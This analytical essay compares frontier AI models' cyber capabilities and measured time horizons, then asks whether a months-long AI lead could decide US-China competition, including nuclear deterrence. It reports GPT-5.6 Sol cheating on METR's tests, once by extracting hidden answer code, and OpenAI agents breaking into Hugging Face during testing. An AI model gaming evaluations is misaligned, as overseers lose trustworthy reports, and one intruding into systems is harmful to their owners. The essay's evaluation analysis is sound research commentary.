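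A hash can establish a date, but it can't show whether an older model would have found the same flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found this hard to settle. At 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organizations had also begun searching much harder, and Anthropic paid for much of the computing. A large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

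The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library for transferring data, had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than the earlier tools. His view deserves some weight because he was not selling a model or a security service. Several partners praised Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had given them free access, and some sell security products. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That doesn't show that these models could have found the flaws, since recognizing a flaw can be easier than finding it in a large program.

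Epoch AI found a much clearer advance in exploiting flaws, or turning known weaknesses into working attacks. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, but an error in the trend line would move both estimates in the same direction, so the order of the two models is more certain than the overlap suggests. Many of the scores came from the developers, which is a larger concern.

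People comparing the two models were also sometimes discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had received an early checkpoint, a copy saved before Anthropic finished training the model. That version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, but the partners received a much stronger one.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed Anthropic's permission to use Mythos Preview but tested the model itself, so its results do not depend on Anthropic's claims. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step network attack that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

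A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed over many attempts, so these results don't establish a clear lead. The table gives 95 percent intervals for that long-run rate.

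| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Long-run success rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3–45% |

The newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had nine successes between them in 20 attempts. If the models were equally good and those successes were distributed at random among the attempts, one model would have at least three more than the other about 37 percent of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

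Other results make it more likely that the difference is real. Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no other model had finished it. If the models were equally good on both networks, chance would produce a combined difference this large only about 7 percent of the time. But two is a small sample of the world's networks, no matter how many attempts a model makes on each.

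### A time horizon at the edge of the test

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates human times for more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model six times on each. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

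METR estimated that the early version of Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. When it added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds on 60 percent of the longest tasks in a test, which take people 16 hours. Its odds of success are 1.5 to 1, and the horizon is the task length at which they fall to 1 to 1. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, the horizon is 24 hours. If they fall by only a fifth with each doubling, it is about 56 hours. Analysts can't tell which rate is right without testing longer tasks, so the estimate has a wide interval, especially at the upper end.

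AISI ran into the same problem with its own cyber tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit on how much text it could process. These tasks can show that both models are strong, but not which is stronger at longer work.

As of September, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, and it says its coverage is not a complete record of the most capable models. Its chart therefore could not show how far Anthropic was ahead of its closest rival.

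### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

METR's result alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that success half the time is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that the test was not broken because it still had "plenty of headroom" at 80 percent reliability. He also cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos Preview not far off the trend on Epoch AI's general index, the ECI.

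He was right about the low bar. A program that fails half the time may be useful to an engineer who checks its work, but not to a company that sends the results straight to customers. His argument about headroom is harder to apply to hacking, since Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest cyber tasks every time. The ECI also does not contradict Anthropic's main claim in April, because a model can be close to the trend in general ability and seven months ahead of it in writing exploits.

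Other commentators saw a much larger general advance. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours and estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It also cited Anthropic's report that the model had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Two successes in three tasks are consistent with a long-run success rate from about 10 to 99 percent.

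AISI calculated that METR's horizons, at 80 percent reliability, had been doubling every 4.2 months before Mythos Preview. At the same pace, the 50 percent horizon would have grown from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 17 hours two months later. Growth to 87 hours would have meant a year of progress in those two months. METR's result of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with both, so it does not support either Marcus or his opponents.

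On the day of Anthropic's announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of about 16 hours, based on the relationship between earlier models' general scores and their horizons. This was close to the lower bound METR later published, but METR's test could not have shown whether the prediction was too low.

The evidence from the ECI was also less independent than it seemed. Benjamin Todd noted in a newsletter that Epoch had not yet published an official score for Mythos Preview. He contrasted outside estimates, which put the model on trend, with Anthropic's own version of the index, which suggested six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter pointed out that both used the same data points from Anthropic. Comparing them therefore could not settle whether the model was on trend for people who trusted neither the company nor its critics.

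### How long the lead lasted

The length of the lead depends on which version of Mythos Preview, and which of its achievements, a rival has to match. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 equaled the earlier version's three complete attacks. It did not equal the newer version's six or finish Cooling Tower, but there were too few attempts to be sure how large the gap was. AISI described both models as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, which suggests OpenAI was never far behind.

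OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, probably passed Mythos Preview at writing exploits during the summer. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 78.5 percent on ExploitBench, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent in CAISI's July tests. The two test setups may have differed, though 21 points is a large gap to explain that way. Anthropic had also released Claude Mythos 5, which it considered modestly better than the preview, so Sol's higher score than the April model does not show that OpenAI had passed Anthropic.

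Developers of open-weight models took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that the best ones trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 narrow tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure came from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

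If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that inference because its estimate compared open models with closed ones released before the jumps in April. A lag measured during steady progress might not hold after a sudden advance.

Kimi K3 completed the attack once, about three months after Anthropic's announcement, which is a short lag. But it averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6 and five fewer than the earlier Mythos Preview. The average is the better guide because it includes the progress made in every attempt. By August, UK AISI and CAISI noted that four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack, so completing it no longer set one developer apart.

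In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, in a controlled offline test by Epoch AI. It failed against Chrome. The model worked from flaws that developers had already found and fixed, so the test did not measure its ability to find flaws. The result shows that a serious capability had spread to a model anyone can download. Epoch did not run the same test on Mythos Preview, so the result does not establish that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

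Public ECI results do not show that any Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview either. The estimates put Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 roughly level with American models from early 2026, before Anthropic's announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in the autumn, may be closer to Mythos Preview.

Among American developers, the overall lead has changed hands since then. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, set an ECI record of 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 broke it on November 9 with a score of 174. At the recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year, that five-point difference is about four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues also give Astra a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next release. That leaves a 28 percent chance that Anthropic had already retaken the lead in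 September.

### When a model cheats on the test

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50 percent horizon depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
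|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people ten hours. It solves eight legitimately, cheats on six and fails the other six. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the analyst discards those six attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The 50 percent horizon is below ten hours under the first method and above ten hours under the other two.

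None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is obviously right. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all of GPT-5.6 Sol's data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

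Anthropic's Mythos Preview would be ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours compared with 11.3 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead under the most generous rule. METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

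Some of those other scores came from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that none of its conclusions changed. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. Outside tests of unreleased models usually require some such agreement, so readers need to know the agreement's terms as well as the test's result.

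### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on what the model needs to see, carries out the model's actions and determines how much the model remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to learn as it plays and remember what it learned on earlier moves. A model scores higher if it needs fewer actions compared with people.

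In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

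OpenAI had a commercial reason to complain, but its argument was also good because ChatGPT uses the same two settings. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that these settings put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize answered that it leaves each company's special settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. A comparison is also fair if each model runs with its own developer's best settings, but not if only one does.

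When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 percent with a second harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness.

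OpenAI highlighted the 99.9 percent in its launch announcement, and many news outlets compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed this out and admitted that TNW's own coverage had done the same. The 7.8 percent came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent, which makes the improvement 55 points, not 92. The difference in harness made a real advance look larger, but between two closely matched models it could change which one appeared to be ahead.

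It could also decide whether a model appeared better than people. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all the games, but not everyone solves them efficiently. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. If that holds for the private games, Astra with the standard harness already scored higher than the average person.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

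Developers also publish measures of progress that outsiders cannot reproduce. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

A share like this can vary with the unit used to measure it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks and its model leads 26 of them. If those 26 would each take a researcher one hour and the other 74 would each take ten, the model leads 26 percent of the tasks but only about 3 percent of the working hours. The word "lead" is also open to interpretation, since a person may still choose the question and judge the answer.

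The increase since February is better evidence than the level, if Anthropic kept the same definitions and rating method. But it measures change within one company. To calculate a lead, an analyst would need the same measure from OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic also has commercial and political reasons to publish a high figure.

If the work Claude does is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company's models should start to improve faster than the earlier trend, which outsiders can check. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score was above the previous trend for reasoning models, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point.

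## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). He was assuming that a lead in AI can settle the contest between the two countries. Most published estimates put the American lead at about six or seven months. A lead of that size would be decisive only if it let the United States impose an outcome that China, a nuclear power, could neither prevent nor make too damaging for the United States to pursue.

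### How a fixed lag could become a larger lead

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If each model speeds up work on the next, a rival that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability.

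If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

2^(lag / doubling time)

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a model 6.5 months behind the leader would have a time horizon about 3 times shorter. If time horizons doubled every month, the same lag would make it about 90 times shorter.

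| Time for capability to double | Lag of 6.5 months | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 3.1 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 months | 9.5 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 1 month | about 90 | 4,096 | about 17 million |

The last figure is not credible, since no technology doubles every month for two years. The smaller figures also need a unit. On METR's scale, a factor of 3 could mean that one country's best model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and the other's succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, which would not make the first country three times as powerful.

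Suppose Country A's and Country B's models both double in capability every four months, and B is 6.5 months behind. A's models then become good enough to automate research and start doubling every month. B's models keep doubling every four months and take 6.5 months to reach the same point. By then, A's lead has grown from threefold to 90-fold.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that an advantage in computing power "compounds". A company with more chips can run more experiments, find better training methods and have its models do more of the research. This is a good reason to expect American companies to speed up first, but a weaker reason to expect the gap to keep growing once Chinese companies have sped up too.

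The factor of 90 lasts only if B stays 6.5 months behind after its own research has accelerated. That could happen if the delay comes from a step that takes a fixed time, such as figuring out a rival's new method. But if B can copy the methods quickly and lacks only chips, the gap in capability should shrink back toward threefold, which at the faster pace is a lag of only about seven weeks.

### What the formula leaves out

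Each doubling may take more work than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If A's first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 20 percent longer than the one before, A completes about 4.5 doublings in 6.5 months, and its lead is about 23-fold instead of 90-fold.

Theft could erase most of even that lead. If B steals a model that A finished a month ago, and capability doubles monthly, the ratio falls to 2. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight. Citing a 2024 RAND report, he judges that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model for many users, so theft closes a gap in capability faster than a gap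 in computing power.

China may also reach the fast phase sooner than its average lag suggests. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories are closest to American ones in coding, where they also appear to have copied the most.

A state also has to turn a better model into something it can use against an opponent. Anthropic expects this to take "weeks, not years" for skills such as autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating swarms of drones. That is plausible when the state already has the drones and needs only new software. But new drones also require minerals, components, factories, engineers and supply lines, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?*, an essay in a newsletter on education and AI.

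One country's lead over another in AI models can disappear or reverse before either has used them to produce a weapon. Suppose a new model lets the United States design a better drone that takes 24 months to put into production, and China has an equally good model 6.5 months later. If Chinese factories need 18 months, the Chinese drone appears two weeks after the American one. If they need only 12, it appears more than five months earlier.

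### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic describes two possible outcomes of the competition. In one, the United States and its allies tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. This lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

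In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and its hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world. Anthropic concludes that democracies would then have no security advantage over China in AI, even though they had developed it first.

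The lag in that second scenario is about as long as the present one. So Anthropic does not think a lead of a few months would be decisive, and hopes for one about two to four times as long. It also warns that calling the competition a race wrongly implies a finish line. It thinks four things will matter: better models, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability during the economic transition. It accepts that China could make up for weaker models by doing better at adoption and sales.

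Anthropic does not explain how the longer lead would produce deterrence. At the recent doubling time of four months, a lead of 12 to 24 months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 8 to 64, but Anthropic does not say what either margin would let the United States do to China that it cannot do now. The scenarios also leave out most of the ways the other side could respond. In the first, Beijing spends more on chips but otherwise accepts falling behind. In the second, Washington fails to respond as its lead shrinks. Anthropic would gain commercially from some of the policies it recommends, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors.

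Claude Mythos Preview gives some evidence of what a short lead can achieve. According to Anthropic, access to the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in the whole of 2025. A head start of a few months is valuable if users install the fixes before a rival gets a similar model. But people use Firefox all over the world, so the fixes protected Chinese users as well as American ones and gave neither country power over the other.

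### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wanted companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. A follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposed a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

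Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, quotes Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. On that reasoning, the present lead is too short for his plan. The average lag of seven months, plus two months for models that American companies have not released, comes to nine months. The rest of the extra year or two would have to come from widening the lead or from Chinese restraint, and Amodei wants to try both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals for widening the lead, which include restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft and distillation.

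Pursuing a large lead over China and safety talks with it at the same time may be difficult. Anthropic argues that the talks have the best prospects when the American lead is large. But Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance. In September, when the United States was months rather than years ahead, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This modest step shows that some cooperation is possible without the lead Anthropic wants.

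In a December 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian wrote that she had asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In her view, American policy implies that a larger lead is always better. She argues that fear of losing leads people to misread other Chinese strengths as signs that China is about to catch up. For example, they cite a few prominent researchers who returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks.

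Qian is right that demanding a larger lead, without saying how large, can postpone regulation forever. How much lead a country needs depends on what it wants to do with it. It may need a few months to repair its software before a rival can attack it, but it needs many years to build a missile shield before the rival can respond.

The other ChinaTalk essay disputes the assumption that every month of American delay costs a month of lead. It estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if it did not benefit from following close behind American laboratories. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the true gap might hardly change.

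Holding models back from release does not slow their development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so delaying release longer would not have prevented that attack. To reduce such risks, companies would have to slow development, for example by limiting the computing power they use or how far they automate research.

ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, halving a 16-fold advantage would reduce the resulting lead from about 12 months to nine, before accounting for Chinese copying. If copying still saved China 6.5 months, the American lead would eventually fall from about six months to about three, and a further halving would leave almost no lead.

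These estimates assume that Chinese companies won't change how they develop models. A Chinese company that could no longer rely on new American models would have more reason to create its own training data and invest in its own methods. Copying also helps only while someone else is ahead, so its benefit would shrink as China caught up.

Parrack thinks computing power matters more than the lead in months. He estimates the United States has nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The extra compute should let the American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If it cut its research compute to twice its rival's, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that a laboratory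 might lose little by slowing down, since accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

Parrack considers the objection that China could respond by combining its laboratories. If three equal Chinese laboratories pooled their compute, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to about 1.2-fold, and the American laboratory would work only about 8 percent faster than the combined Chinese one. American companies could also pool their compute, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them face legal obstacles and would need government support.

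Parrack also values the compute left over for running models. If China put half its compute into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China. If four American laboratories each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14. He suggests that the United States could then field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. That would help, but it would not guarantee safety, because a hacker may need only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

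### What the side that is behind might do

In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put China "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard objects that this skips several steps. An advantage matters if it works outside a benchmark, survives the other side's countermeasures, and lasts long enough for its owner to use it at scale. Amodei might answer that governments cannot wait for proof, because by the time they have it, it could be too late to respond.

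The same reasoning gives China a motive to stop the United States. If a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies, Chinese leaders can expect a similar American lead to let the United States dominate China. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Policies that widen the American lead to prevent conflict could therefore provoke it.

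In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They argued that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it already described the leading AI powers' situation.

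Their argument accounts for the response that Anthropic's scenarios leave out, but it depends on a rival recognizing a dangerous project in time. Chinese intelligence would have to judge progress inside American laboratories from hiring, power use, stolen documents and the companies' own claims, which the companies have reasons to exaggerate. A wrong estimate could lead China to attack a project that was years from success, or to act too late. Sabotage might also fail if the laboratory had copies of its model elsewhere. Bombing a data center in the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, so a state that threatened to do it would have to believe its own nuclear weapons would deter retaliation.

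### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state could answer even a very large AI lead by threatening to destroy its rival's cities. A decisive lead would therefore have to include a way to find, disable or intercept nearly all of that state's nuclear weapons.

AI could help most against missiles on trucks, by finding them faster. Suppose a truck drives at 40 kilometers an hour, an American warhead takes 12 minutes to arrive, and analysts need 10 minutes to find the truck in an image. In those 22 minutes the truck could move almost 15 kilometers in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 680 square kilometers. If one warhead destroys any truck within three kilometers, covering that area takes at least 24 warheads. If AI cuts the search to one minute, the area shrinks to about 240 square kilometers, and eight or nine warheads could cover it.

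For 100 trucks, the total falls from about 2,400 warheads to about 840. The United States has roughly 1,670 strategic warheads deployed, so on these assumptions it would have enough to try the attack only with faster analysis. This supports Lieber and Press's 2017 argument that better sensors were making nuclear forces harder to hide.

The attacker would still have to tell the launchers apart from other trucks. Suppose the 100 launchers are among a million other trucks, and an AI system identifies 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes one in a thousand ordinary trucks for a launcher. It finds 99 launchers, misses one and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Striking every suspected launcher would take more than ten times as many warheads as striking only the real ones. Tracking the suspected launchers for several days would remove many of the false alarms, but the owner could add decoys and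 use its own AI to plan routes that satellites seldom see.

Submarines pose a different problem, because AI can only analyze signals that a sensor has picked up. It might make existing sensors more useful by separating a submarine's faint noise from the sounds of waves and ships, but it cannot find a submarine that no sensor is close enough to detect. Suppose a rival has four submarines at sea, and the attacker knows where each one is 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The attacker knows all four positions at once only 66 percent of the time. At 99 percent for each submarine, the figure rises to 96 percent, but the attacker must still destroy all four before any of them can fire.

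The attacker could not easily confirm those percentages either. It could test the system on its own submarines, whose positions it knows, but a rival's submarines may sound and behave differently. If the system finds only four of five submarines, its output may not show that one is missing. Wu's argument that doubt can deter an attacker would still apply to an attacker with excellent AI.

A cyberattack on the rival's command network could in principle stop missiles the attacker had never found. A lead of a few months in AI seems most likely to matter here, since the attacker may need no new hardware. Even against AISI's undefended test network, Mythos Preview succeeded in at most six of ten attempts. An attacker with a 60 percent chance of blocking a launch order would face a 40 percent chance of retaliation. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and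 the rival might repair the flaw being exploited at any time. The rival could also authorize its missile crews in advance to fire, though this would risk an unauthorized launch.

Missile defense would have to stop whatever survived. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping ten warheads, the defense needs about a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one. If one interceptor succeeds 60 percent of the time, that takes six interceptors per warhead, or 60 in all. If AI raised the rate to 80 percent, by helping to tell warheads from decoys, 40 would be enough. Stopping 200 warheads with the same confidence would take about 1,200 interceptors even at the higher rate, and a rival could add warheads while the defender was still building them.

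Combining these methods poses the greatest danger to deterrence, because none has to work perfectly if the others remove most of the surviving weapons. But new sensors, warheads and interceptors take years to build, much longer than the current lag in AI, and the rival would see many of them coming. A lead of a few months could therefore matter only through software that improves equipment the attacker already has. People who expect AI to expose nuclear forces often overlook how the hiding side would use its own AI, while those who dismiss the danger tend to wrongly assume that the searching side will not get much better.

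### Whether nuclear superiority has won crises

An advantage too small for a disarming strike might still win concessions, if the weaker side feared war more. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued this about nuclear weapons in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). In his theory, a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down first. Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject both the theory and his reading of history in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center.

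Deterrence discourages an opponent from acting, while compellence forces an opponent to do something. A small survivable force can deter an attack on its owner's territory because the owner would plausibly retaliate. A threat to start a nuclear war over a lesser dispute is much harder to believe, even if the state making it has more weapons.

They also cite a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in which states with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 16 percent of their attempts to coerce states without them, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 percent of their attempts. These figures make it hard to argue that nuclear weapons bring easy victories. But they do not show that the weapons made coercion less effective, because nuclear states may have made harder demands or faced opponents who had already refused to give way.

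Sechser has a more theoretical objection to Kroenig. If both sides know the nuclear balance and it determines who will give way, the weaker side should concede at once and there should be no crisis. If they don't know the balance, it cannot guide their decisions. The objection holds only if nothing else affects how much risk each side will accept. A leader who knows the balance may still misjudge how much the other side cares about an island or an ally, and in such a crisis the balance could affect each side's chances without deciding the outcome.

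During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. On the first day, Kennedy doubted that a few more Soviet missiles made any difference, saying the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have substantially deterred him. He secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviets withdrew theirs from Cuba. Because the agreement was secret, Americans could believe for decades that firmness alone had resolved the crisis.

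Kroenig relies partly on C. Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's treasury secretary, who said that American nuclear superiority had made the Soviets back off. Six other officials denied in 1982 that this superiority had been important. Kroenig discounts their statement because he thinks they wanted to criticize President Reagan's military buildup. Preble and Ruiz reply that he is not equally suspicious of Dillon, a Republican, and that Dillon did not know about the missile trade.

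Preble and Ruiz's evidence about Kennedy is strong, but it comes mainly from the stronger side. Kennedy's fear shows that superiority did not make him feel safe. Whether it frightened Khrushchev into withdrawing depends on Soviet evidence. They cite a note on a letter to Fidel Castro, in which Khrushchev wrote that he had achieved his goal by getting an American promise not to invade Cuba, but he had an obvious reason to describe a retreat as a success.

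The Soviet threats against China in 1969 are a better test because the stronger side was openly trying to coerce the weaker one. After Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in March, Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The CIA's director made these approaches public on August 27. On September 11 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart in Beijing and agreed to talks. By mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

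Kroenig counts the Soviet threats against China as a success for nuclear superiority. Preble and Ruiz point out that China gave up no territory, that the border talks produced no settlement for more than two decades, and that Soviet officers feared a long war against China's huge army. But they go too far in concluding that the threats only made China do what it was already inclined to do, since they acknowledge that China had been resisting talks. China had very few nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union's overwhelming advantage obtained only a meeting.

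The other two crises provide less evidence. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel although their leaders suspected it had nuclear weapons, and the United States raised its military alert level when it feared Soviet intervention. Kroenig credits American nuclear superiority with keeping the Soviets out, while Preble and Ruiz think ordinary military and diplomatic interests explain why they stayed out. In the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, neither government reliably knew which side had the nuclear advantage, and much of the record is still secret.

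Preble and Ruiz argue that each crisis was unique and that scholars should not treat such events as data for general laws. If they are right, four crises can neither confirm nor refute Kroenig's theory. But the crises do show that he needs more evidence than a list of cases in which the side with more weapons did well.

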